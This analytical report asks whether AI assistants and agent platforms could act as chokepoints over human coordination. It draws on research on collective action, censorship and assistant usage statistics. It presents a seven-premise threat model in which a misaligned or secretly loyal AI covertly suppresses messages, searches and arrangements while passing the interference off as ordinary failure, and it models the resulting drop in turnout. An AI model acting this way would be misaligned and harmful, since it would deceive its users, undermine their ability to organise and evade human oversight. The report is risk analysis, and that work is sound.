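# AI assistants and agent platforms as chokepoints over human coordination

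## AI assistants as intermediaries, and the argument that they form a chokepoint

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI are programs that use language models to answer questions, write text and carry out tasks for people. People first used them to get facts and drafts, but increasingly also let them search, write to other people, arrange meetings and buy things. In each of these tasks, the assistant is an intermediary between its user and somebody else, as telephone exchanges and search engines were before it.

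A few companies run most AI assistants. People who want to change something usually have to find each other, agree on a plan and turn up. If they rely on assistants to find each other and make the arrangements, whoever directs the assistants may be able to stop them. This is most worrying when people want to oppose an AI or the people who control one. Resistance here means organised attempts to expose, refuse, limit or shut down such an AI or its controllers. It draws on coordination, the wider activity of people adjusting their actions to one another so that they can do together what none could do alone.

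### Models, assistants, agents and platforms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a company adjusts by training until the model continues text in useful ways. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. An assistant is the product built around the model, and it includes an account, a record of earlier conversations, filters, and standing instructions from the company that users do not normally see. An assistant that also acts in other services with little supervision, such as by sending a message or paying a bill, is an AI agent. An agent platform is the service that runs many people's agents and provides the accounts, rules and list of tools the agents may use.

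Whoever controls a layer has some control over what passes through it. A developer who retrains a model changes every assistant that uses the new version. A company that changes a product's standing instructions changes the product for all its users at once. A platform can bar all its agents from using a particular messenger. Assistants also depend on older layers that their makers may not own. The phone's operating system determines which programs may read notifications, the messenger's owner determines whether software may write in a person's name, and a shop can turn away customers that are not human. An agent can't finish a job if any layer it needs blocks it.

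*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), an essay from Microsoft Research, describes a possible market in which an assistant agent acts for each consumer and a service agent answers for each business. They found little of this in place at the time. Amazon's Rufus worked only inside Amazon, and the general-purpose agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did much of their work by clicking through ordinary websites as a person would. They expected agents to start dealing with each other directly, helped by shared technical rules such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent.

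Language models make it possible for any two agents to communicate without a script, but the agents' owners make the business decision of whether to allow it. They may keep their agents inside "agentic walled gardens", much like today's app stores, or they may allow an open web of agents, in which any agent can deal with any other, just as any browser can open any website. Meta's free service agents for business pages, launched in March 2025, are an example of a walled garden, since only users of Meta's platforms could reach them. The essay is about trade, but other dealings, such as a dispute with a landlord, would pass through the same agents and face the same restrictions.

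### One task, step by step

A hypothetical tenant in a block of forty flats has had no proper heating for weeks and suspects that some of her neighbours have the same problem. She asks her assistant to find them, write to them, arrange a meeting and pay for a room.

| Step | What the assistant selects | What people see as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Where to look (the building's chat group, review sites, the local paper), which words to search for, how to rank the results | The tenant sees a short list and nothing of what fell off it |
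| Matching | Whether a neighbour's post about "cold radiators" concerns the same fault, and whether privacy allows it to name the writer | The tenant learns, or does not learn, that flat 14 has the problem too |
| Writing | The wording, the channel, the hour, the number of people to write to | Neighbours see an invitation to a tenants' meeting, or a vague enquiry about heating |
| Receiving | The neighbours' own assistants sort and summarise incoming messages | A neighbour sees the full text, one line of it, or nothing |
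| Replies | Which answers to report, and how to sum them up | The tenant reads that eleven people are keen, or that interest is modest; the neighbours hear how many others are coming |
| Date | Which free hours to propose, and to whom | Some neighbours get a date that they can make |
| Room and payment | Which rooms to show, whether to retry after a failed payment | The tenant sees a booking or an apology; the neighbours see an address or a postponement |

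Almost everything in the middle column is what a good assistant ought to do. Users don't want every search result read out. Holding back a stranger's mass message protects the user from spam, and declining to name the writer of a post protects the writer. A single case is therefore very hard to judge from outside, because honest judgement and deliberate hindrance can produce the same short list.

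The tenant can check only some of the steps. She will notice if there is no room on Thursday, but not if a name is missing from a list, unless she searches again some other way. The neighbour whose assistant filed her message away has no reason to look for it. If she and her neighbours use the same company's assistant, that company handles the invitation both when she sends it and when they receive it.

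If the tenant lives in a building with forty flats around one staircase, she can easily find the other tenants by knocking on doors. But if her landlord owns thirty buildings across a city and the tenants have never met, the search brings the group into existence, and a poor search leaves each tenant thinking that the problem is theirs alone.

### What makes an intermediary a chokepoint

An intermediary stands between people, or between people and a service, and can affect what passes between them. Most intermediaries are harmless because people can go around them. To be a chokepoint, an intermediary must carry much of the traffic, be able to treat some of it differently from the rest, and have users who can't replace it soon enough to matter.

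SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, is a standard example of an intermediary that carries a large share of traffic. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) reports that by 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. For a group of people, the important measure is how much of their own traffic an intermediary carries. An assistant with a tenth of a country's users may handle nearly all the business of one tenants' association if the organisers all use it.

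A chokepoint, unlike a weak spot, can be used to block some traffic and let the rest through. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. The cables carried a great deal of traffic, and nobody could replace them quickly. But a severed cable stops everything it carries, regardless of content, and everyone knows that something has broken. An intermediary that can read the messages it carries can stop one and deliver the next.

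How long people can wait for a replacement depends on what they are trying to do. Competition may well drive a bad assistant out of the market in two years, but that is too late for a tenant whose meeting is on Thursday. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications on which international trade relied. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless, which had to be made to work before it could serve as a substitute. Farrell and Newman point out that a challenger to an established hub must offer a better service and also get many users to move together. People stay on Facebook, for example, unless they know that everyone else is leaving. People who wanted to abandon an AI assistant together might have to arrange the move through that same assistant.

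Farrell and Newman use the word "chokepoint" more narrowly, for one of two ways that states turn economic networks into weapons. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers can watch everyone, a state with access to a hub gathers the information that flows through it. In the chokepoint effect, the state limits or penalises other people's use of the hub. To produce either effect, a state needs a central position in the network, legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The United States and its allies could together use SWIFT both to gather information and to exclude others. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be excluded. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized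 Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence for any "actor" that exploits its place in a network, so the idea can apply to a company and perhaps to an AI.

The two effects are closely linked in an assistant. The tenant tells it in plain words whom she wants to reach and why, so anyone watching the traffic knows which messages would be worth stopping. The parallel with states is poor in another respect. A state excludes a bank to coerce someone, and coercion works only if the target knows about it. In the argument about assistants, the targets mistake interference for bad luck or lack of interest. The history of financial sanctions offers little evidence on whether anyone could keep interference hidden in this way over time.

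It is also unclear whether assistants will become hubs in Farrell and Newman's sense. They trace hubs to economies of scale, network effects (a service gains value as more people join it), and the tendency of newcomers to connect to whatever is already well connected. They exclude commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure. An assistant that only writes good letters somewhat resembles such a commodity, because a letter is equally good whichever assistant the recipient uses. But an agent that can deal only with other agents on its own platform is a network product. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that low switching costs could make intermediaries compete fiercely, while walled gardens could concentrate the market among a few companies.

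### The argument in seven premises

Spelled out, the argument that AI assistants could become a chokepoint against resistance runs as follows.

1. Resistance needs coordination, and an opponent can break coordination by interfering with information (who else is aggrieved, who else is coming) and with arrangements (messages, dates, rooms, money).
2. People delegate much of that work to AI assistants and agents.
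3. Few systems do the work, so that assistants with different names may share a model, a company or a platform.
4. People cannot replace those systems in the time that matters.
5. One AI could come to direct them. It might be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, or it might carry a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.
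6. Selective interference would be enough. The AI would not have to shut anything down; it could hinder some messages, searches or arrangements while the service otherwise worked normally.
7. Nobody would notice until it was too late to respond.

The full conclusion needs all seven premises, but some weaker and still unpleasant conclusions need fewer. Even without a single directing AI, a company or a government could exploit the same position for its own ends. If people notice the interference, the intermediary can still shut them out openly, as SWIFT can shut out a bank. The premise about delegation is harder to drop, because if people go on organising by telephone and on doorsteps, it makes little difference who controls the assistants.

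Some of the premises are also in tension, because heavier interference is more likely to stop a meeting but more likely to be detected. An AI trying to succeed in secret would have to interfere enough to keep resistance small but little enough to pass for ordinary failure, and the argument does not show that such a level of interference exists. The premises about secrecy and replacement, by contrast, support each other, because a tenant who believes that her neighbours did not care has no reason to look for a different assistant, however many are available.

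### Where the parts of the argument come from

Most of these premises have appeared in print, though seldom together. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in many small steps, as AI replaces human labour and thought in each. They discuss coordination only briefly, suggesting that AI may give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that it "might make coordination amongst humans more difficult" and so weaken resistance to the process.

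They expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that select, interpret and personalise it. They also expect opting out to become difficult or even impossible, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system. A state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and shut it down before it could exert any real pressure. They add that the resulting harm may be hard to recognise in advance.

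These arguments from incentives bear on delegation, replacement and detection, but they don't support the premise that one AI comes to direct the assistants. Kulveit and colleagues designed their scenario to work without coordinated power-seeking, through people and institutions that follow their local incentives. The seven-premise argument may therefore not need to assume that an AI is plotting. If an assistant's owner tuned it only to avoid trouble and please advertisers, it might discourage a good deal of organising without anyone having planned that.

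Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, comes closer to describing deliberate obstruction. Her article *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways in which AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions: seizures of power, extreme wealth, and epistemic interference, by which she means the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. She argues that extreme concentration of power would be bad for most people, so they have reason to unite against it, and those who are gathering power therefore have reason to stop them.

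The means she lists include secrecy, persuasion campaigns, and AI advisers subtly biased towards the companies that built them, whether through deliberate training or carelessness. The speed of change could do similar damage without anyone intending it. In her invented scenario for the 2030s, two AI companies want to merge. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it, most of which are lesser versions of the same two companies' models, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

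A note to the article supports the link between coordination and power with historical examples. Very small forces have carried out successful coups (ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, sixty in Dahomey in 1967), and Hadshar cites the scholar Singh's explanation that coups are coordination games, which the plotters can win by keeping everyone else from coordinating to stop them. The cases show that a few hours of confusion among people who might have intervened can decide who takes power. They involve soldiers and officials rather than a whole public, and the confusion had to last only until the plotters were in charge.

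In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that she expects people to use AIs "as intermediaries between themselves and the world". Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, found this hard to believe, because people already distrust what ChatGPT tells them about its maker. Hadshar partly agreed, saying that people might stop using assistants if they became bad enough, and so avoid the worst outcomes. She worried more about assistants that were not quite bad enough for that, because people would find it hard to give them up collectively. She also worried that events would move too fast for people to keep up without AI. She thought that the information habits of journalists and judges might matter more than those of the general public. In her written summary of the conversation, Qureshi described a deliberate form of the problem, in which powerful actors may use AI to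 obscure the truth and so prevent the public from coordinating a response.

Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of her three dynamics and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power by itself. She also accepts that better fact-checking tools could leave people better informed than they are now. Her article is about human power-holders and leaves AI systems that seek power for themselves to other work, so it supports the premise about control only where a person directs the AI.

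*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes government as a loop that takes in information from the public, processes it and responds. It sets out seven threats to that loop, including authority that nobody can audit and the concentration of power, and warns in particular of authority gathering in the companies that provide the models. These threats are relevant to the chokepoint argument's premises about concentration and detection, though the paper's focus is on institutions.

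Kulveit and Hadshar are mostly concerned with what people come to know and believe. But the tenant might know exactly what was wrong and still have nobody come to the meeting because the invitations went out late.

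## Coordination: what people need in order to act together

The tenant's meeting can fail before anyone tries to book a room. Her neighbours may not know that other flats are cold. They may know but expect nobody to turn up, or they may all be willing to come but never agree on an evening. The first premise of the chokepoint argument is that resistance has to overcome the same obstacles and that an opponent can restore them. Researchers have studied these obstacles one at a time, mostly in riots, revolutions and street protests.

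In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part if enough others do, whereas in a free-rider problem, each person would rather leave the work to others, however many take part. Chwe (2001) points out in *Rational Ritual* that a free-rider problem calls for new motives, such as penalties for shirkers, while people in a coordination problem already have the motive and lack only assurance about each other. They may want different things. A protest may draw militants who will march in a small group, moderates who wait until marching looks reasonable, and hangers-on who like a crowd. An intermediary that controls messages can take assurance away from all three, but it has much less influence in a free-rider problem, where people would stay home anyway.

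### Learning that others share a grievance

People who dislike a government, a landlord or an employer often keep quiet about it, and each person's silence makes the others feel more alone. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

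In Kuran's model, a person's private view *x* lies between 0 (the government's position) and 1 (the opposition's). The person sides publicly with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here *S* is the share of the public that the person expects to support the opposition. *F* is the reward of belonging to the opposition's camp, such as comradeship and a sense of importance, and *f* is the same kind of reward for belonging to the government's camp. Each grows with the size of its camp. *N* is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which grows as the person's public position gets closer to their private one. When *S* is low, someone who privately wants the government gone may still praise it. As *S* rises, the people who most want change speak up first, which raises *S* again and leads those who want it a little less to speak up too.

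A change in expectations can start a revolution only if enough of this hidden support exists. In one of Kuran's cases, everyone joins the opposition once people believe it has more than 20% support. In another, people have to believe it has more than 50%, and it ends up with 80%. In a third, no change in expectations, however large, would start a revolution. Kuran chose these cases to show what is possible and did not estimate them from any country. They suggest that hiding dissent is worth the effort for an opponent of the revolution only where a shift in expectations could tip the balance.

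Grievance alone is a poor predictor of revolt. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly (1972), who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. People can also badly misjudge each other's views without censorship. Chwe reports a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. An intermediary could prolong an existing mistake like this by leaving it uncorrected.

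In Kuran's account, silence also protects dissatisfied people, because it keeps their rulers as ignorant of their discontent as everyone else. AI assistants could remove that protection, since a tenant who is afraid to complain to her neighbours may complain freely to her assistant.

### Expecting others to act

Even when all the tenants in a building know that their flats are cold, each may wait to see who else is willing to confront the landlord. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes this hesitation with a participation threshold, the number or share of others a person must see taking part before joining.

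Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with somebody with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01, yet the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

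The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share taking part at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when a further round adds nobody. Sharp jumps also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) just below 12.2, about six people out of 100 riot. Just above 12.2, nearly all of them do.

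An opponent could make the first crowd end up like the second without changing anybody's mind, by keeping news of the broken window from the person with threshold 1. But a chain reaction this delicate can easily fail without interference. For crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that a crowd contains no instigator, and a 14% chance that it contains one instigator and nobody with the next threshold up. So about half of such crowds produce one rioter or none.

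People also give more weight to some participants than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people out of 100 have joined a riot, and a bystander with a threshold of 50% would stay out if he counted everyone equally. But he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Granovetter calls this weighted share the "perceived proportion". An intermediary that filters messages between friends could change it with less effort than one that filters news about strangers.

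Talking can make such chains much sturdier. The people in Granovetter's square only watch each other. In an earlier working paper, Chwe modelled people who tell each other their thresholds through a social network, and concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is. The stalled riot shows why this could be so. If its two people with a threshold of 2 can talk, each can agree to join if the other does. Together with the instigator they make three, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and the chain runs on to 100. When an assistant writes and sorts people's messages, they hand conversations of this kind over to it.

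### Common knowledge

People may fail to act together even when they have all received the same message. In Chwe's example, two colleagues are separated by other passengers on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If both hear the shout but can't see each other, each may stay on board, unsure whether the other heard. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, both know about the invitation, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, and it allows each colleague to get off expecting the other to do the same.

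Nobody thinks through an endless series of such steps, but the difference between public and private messages is familiar. People openly copied on an email can see who else received it, while people who are blind-copied can't tell whether anyone else did. Chwe applies the same idea to bread in Egypt. When President Sadat tried to raise its price in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper maize flour. People could notice that their own loaf had changed, but without a public event they couldn't know that everyone else had noticed too.

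A study by Arias, described by CASBS, a behavioural science centre at Stanford, tested the effect of publicity by playing the same radio soap opera in private and in public. People who heard it at home on a CD player did not significantly change their attitudes to violence against women, but attitudes did change when it played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Listening together may do more than create common knowledge, for example by letting people discuss the programme afterwards, but the result fits Chwe's account.

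AI assistants tend to turn public messages into private ones. When the tenant pins a notice in the entrance hall, everyone who reads it knows that the others pass it too. If forty assistants each give their users a one-line summary, every household may learn about the meeting without knowing what the rest were told. Chwe describes a similar effect at New York's Metropolitan Opera, which showed the translation on a small private screen for each member of the audience instead of projecting it above the stage. Even with most screens switched on, nobody could be sure that the others were reading. An assistant could therefore weaken common knowledge while reporting everything accurately. It could also strengthen common knowledge, for instance by telling each neighbour who else has received the invitation and accepted.

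Common knowledge sometimes spreads better in close groups than in large, open networks. People whose friends are also friends with each other receive less news from outside but know more about what the rest of their group knows. Chwe uses this to explain why close ties are often better for organising, even though loose ties spread information faster. In his working paper, he similarly finds that cliques (groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else) create enough common knowledge for collective action. A tenants' committee that meets in a kitchen has this advantage whatever AI assistants its members use.

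### A time, a place and money

People who are ready to act still have to arrive at the same place at the same time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to suppose that they had to meet someone in New York on a given day, with no agreed time or place and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Each answer seemed the one that the other person would also think of, though neither was better in itself. Schelling called such answers focal points. The sample was small and came from New Haven, whose trains run into Grand Central, so the answer depended on a shared background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists Schelling among the thinkers who argued that people need something like common knowledge to draw such conclusions about each other.

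A group with a strong focal point is hard to disorganise because nobody has to tell its members when and where to meet. Chwe cites the anthropologist Abner Cohen, who describes how Friday midday prayers in Islam can serve both as a demonstration of loyalty to the political order and as an ideal occasion for rebellion, since all the men of the community are already together. Custom sets the time and place and brings the audience. Tenants who share a staircase can likewise use the entrance hall, but tenants of one landlord spread across thirty buildings have no such place, so somebody has to propose one and make sure that everybody hears of it.

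If one neighbour misses an invitation, the meeting loses that person and whoever would have followed, but if the deposit fails, the whole group loses the room, however keen they are. Someone who interferes with a payment therefore does not need to know who is likely to follow whom. Payment interference is also easier to get round, because any member of the group can try another card or suggest a park, provided that the others hear of the change in time.

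### A simple model of hidden participation

Granovetter's rule makes it possible to estimate how much turnout falls when people see only some of those taking part. The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real movement. A share *s* of the group acts regardless of what others do. Everyone else has a threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The delegated share *d* is the fraction of coordination signals (acceptances, invitations, reports of who is coming) that pass through AI intermediaries, and the hidden fraction *h* is the part of those that the intermediaries suppress. People then see a fraction

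v = 1 − d × h

of the real participation. If half of all signals go through assistants and the assistants hold back a fifth of them, v is 0.9.

When a share *x* is really taking part, people see vx, so the next round consists of the committed share plus everyone else whose threshold is no higher than vx. The process settles where x = s + (1 − s)vx, which gives

x = s / (1 − (1 − s)v).

| Share who act regardless | Nothing hidden (v = 1) | 1% hidden (v = 0.99) | 10% hidden (v = 0.9) | 50% hidden (v = 0.5) |
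|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% |

The first row describes a block of forty flats that starts with two committed households. If no participation is hidden, all forty households eventually take part. If a tenth of it is hidden, about fourteen do, and if half is hidden, about four do. If the block starts with twelve committed households instead, about thirty-two take part even when a tenth of the participation is hidden.

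The two rows differ because hiding participation shrinks each new wave of people joining, and the loss compounds, so it does the most harm to a movement that needs many waves. Two households are 5% of the block. When everyone sees everything, they bring in another 4.75%, who bring in another 4.5%, and each wave is 95% as large as the one before. The waves add up to twenty times the first 5%, which is the whole block. If a tenth of the participation is hidden, each wave is only 85.5% as large as the one before, and the total is only about seven times the first wave. With 30% committed, the total has to be only 3.3 times the original group to include everybody, and hiding a tenth lowers it to 2.7 times.

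Hiding participants has the same effect as making everyone more cautious. When only 90% of participation is visible (v = 0.9), a person who needs to see 18% of people taking part will wait until 20% are. This holds only if people assume they can see all the participation. If they know that a tenth of it is hidden, they can correct for that, and the effect disappears. The premise that interference stops resistance therefore depends on nobody noticing the interference.

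The extent of delegation limits the damage. If only a fifth of the signals pass through assistants, suppressing all of them leaves v at 0.8, and turnout is about 21% in the first case and 68% in the second. Measurement is needed to establish whether *d* is anywhere near a half for organising. The model also omits several factors. Real thresholds have gaps, as in Granovetter's second crowd, which can make a small group more fragile than the smooth formula suggests, while communication between friends makes it sturdier. An opponent who knew which participants mattered most could do more harm by hiding a few of them than by hiding a tenth at random.

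### What Chinese censors removed

Governments that watch their citizens closely have good reason to know which messages threaten them, so their censors' choices are evidence of which messages do. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied these choices in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analyzed a random sample of 127,283 more closely.

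Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers traced each of 87 bursts to an event. They classed an event as collective action if it involved a protest or an organised crowd, concerned people who had organised such things before, or touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests in the past. For these events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than outside it. The difference was −1 point for government policies and −4 points for other news.

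Whether a post criticised the state made little difference to whether the censors removed it. In discussions of three events with potential for collective action (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), they removed about 80% of posts, whether those posts attacked the state or supported it. On the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they removed about 10%, again regardless of side. They even removed posts about a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province.

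These removals covered far more than calls to protest. King and colleagues suggest that the censors removed any post about an event that might mobilise people, without trying to judge each post's own power to do so. The reason they give, citing Kuran, is that news of people acting together can itself bring out more people, so a plain report may have the same effect as a call to join.

Other researchers have questioned how tolerant of criticism the censors were. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* points out that a significant portion of the sampled posts coincided with official campaigns inviting comment on proposed policies, so the analysis mixed criticism the state had invited with unsolicited criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* discusses the collective-action explanation alongside Tai's (2014) argument that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.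 Censors can act on both motives at once. The first premise depends only on the finding that the censors put great effort into breaking up collective action, which these objections do not undermine.

The study shows what the censors feared but does not measure how many protests they prevented. It also concerns interference that people could see. The sites posted notices saying that a page had been deleted or was under investigation, sometimes with cartoon policemen. The removals were visible in the way a total internet shutdown is, so they are weak evidence about what hidden interference would achieve.

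### What social networks added

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, Russia's dominant social network, affected participation in the protests of 2011. Cities where many people use a social network may differ in other ways that make protest likely, so simply comparing them with other cities would prove little. But VK happened to spread early to the home cities of people who had studied alongside its founder in St Petersburg. The paper compares those cities with the home cities of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later.

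A 10% increase in VK's penetration raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. The researchers conclude that VK mainly made it easier to organise. The network does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government. Where VK was more widespread, support for the government was, if anything, higher just before the protests, and fewer people said they were ready to join one.

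They also found that, for a given number of VK users, cities whose users were more divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. This complicates the case against concentration. Spreading organisers over many services would make them harder to censor and limit the harm any one intermediary could do, but this evidence suggests it would also make protests harder to organise.

A much larger experiment separated the effect of a reminder from the effect of seeing friends take part. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) describes a study run with Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a message that encouraged them to vote, linked to their polling place, and showed pictures of up to six friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 600,000 saw the same message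 without the pictures of friends, and a similar number saw no message. The researchers then checked the public voting records of about six million users.

The message without friends made no measurable difference to turnout, although it included a running count of how many Facebook users had said they voted. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39% more likely to vote than people who saw no message. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 indirectly, nearly all among close friends of people who saw it. This fits Granovetter's suggestion that friends count for more than strangers. It also means that removing the six pictures of friends would have removed the effect.

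The effect on any one person was tiny. Voting is also easy to coordinate, because it is legal and fairly private, and the state sets the date and provides and pays for the polling places. The experiment shows that a platform can change how many people act by changing which participants they see, but not how large the change would be when taking part is dangerous.

### When a large turnout keeps people at home

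All of this assumes that people are more likely to act when they expect others to join them. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption among about 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would go. The day before the march, they told a random subset of the students how many of their fellow students had said they planned to go. Afterwards, they asked the students whether they had gone.

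Students who had guessed too low now expected a larger turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one and became more likely to. Economists call this strategic substitution, in which a person treats other people's effort as a replacement for their own. It is the reverse of a threshold and closer to the free-rider problem, which Chwe distinguishes from coordination.

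The march took place every year on a date that everyone knew, so the students didn't need the news to find it, and few can have feared being the only person there, unlike tenants deciding whether to be the first to withhold rent. Each student also received the information separately, which changed private expectations without creating common knowledge. Even so, the experiment tested the visibility model's assumption that people are more likely to go when they expect a higher turnout, and found the opposite.

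If many people behave like these students, hiding how many people plan to join a protest could make it bigger, because someone who expects a small march may decide that it needs them. An opponent who suppressed every sign of support would keep cautious people at home but also bring out those who feel a duty to help. To be sure of reducing turnout, the opponent would have to know who belonged to each group.

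## Dependence: how much people now hand to AI assistants

The second premise of the chokepoint argument is that people now hand much of the work of organising to AI assistants. Companies and survey researchers publish many figures about these assistants, but most of the figures support only a weaker claim.

People use an assistant when they turn to it, rely on it when they accept its output without checking, and depend on it when they could not quickly do without it. The tenant uses her assistant if she asks it which neighbours have cold radiators. She relies on it if she invites only the people on its list, without checking the building's chat group herself. She depends on it if she could not reach her neighbours by Thursday without it. The assistant can do her little harm if she compares its answers with other sources. If she relies on it, it can leave out flat 14 and she won't find out.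 If she depends on it, its owner can also stop her openly by closing her account.

### Users and hours

OpenAI regularly states how many people use ChatGPT in a week.

| Date | Weekly users stated by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | more than 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

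The 2023 figure comes from a speech by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which the programmer Willison recorded live in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). The other figures for 2025 come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and the February 2026 figure comes from CTV News. The latest figure, 1.2 billion, comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI gave the same figure in December 2026, along with more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

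OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, a count that included users of its programming agent Codex and of ChatGPT Work, which connects to outside applications (Diario Libre, *OpenAI anuncia que tiene más de 1,000 millones de usuarios activos*, 2026). In September, Altman said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT itself every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). Nobody outside the company has audited these counts, and they may not all cover the same products.

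The difference hardly affects the total, because products in which the assistant takes most of the actions still have relatively few users. ChatGPT Work and Codex together had just over 35 million weekly users in September, about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). But the share is growing fast. Earlier in the year, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI put Codex at just over two million.

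Hours of use are a better guide than weekly user counts to how large a part assistants play in people's lives, because somebody who asks ChatGPT for one recipe counts as a weekly user. Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app and website use, put worldwide time spent in generative AI apps at 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 and projected 36 billion for the first half of 2026. Divided equally among a billion people, 36 billion hours would be about twelve minutes a day each. People spent roughly another 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026 alone, 41% more than a year earlier.

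Much of the growth in app time may have come before 2026. Sensor Tower estimated app time at 48 billion hours for all of 2025 (Daily Sabah, 2026). If that estimate covers the same apps, people spent almost 31 billion hours in them in the second half of 2025, and app time has since grown by about a sixth rather than doubled.

Business Standard reports that Sensor Tower projected Indians would spend 5.82 billion hours in AI apps across 168 billion sessions in the first half of 2026, up from 1.66 billion hours and 47 billion sessions a year earlier. The number of sessions would more than triple, but the average length would stay at about two minutes, long enough to look something up or have a message reworded.

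Both counts measure use rather than delegation. Hours could even be a misleading measure of delegation, because someone who hands a whole job to an agent may spend less time in the app than someone who asks it twenty questions and then does the job themselves.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, describes what people ask ChatGPT for. The researchers used software to classify a sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, up to July 2025, so that no person had to read them. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. In a second classification, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or a plan, and 11% did neither. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

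In most of the exchanges counted in the 40%, ChatGPT produced text and the user decided what to do with it, so the figure does not measure delegated action. A tenant who asked for an invitation still had to copy it, choose who would get it and send it, so she knew whether it had gone out.

### Search and news

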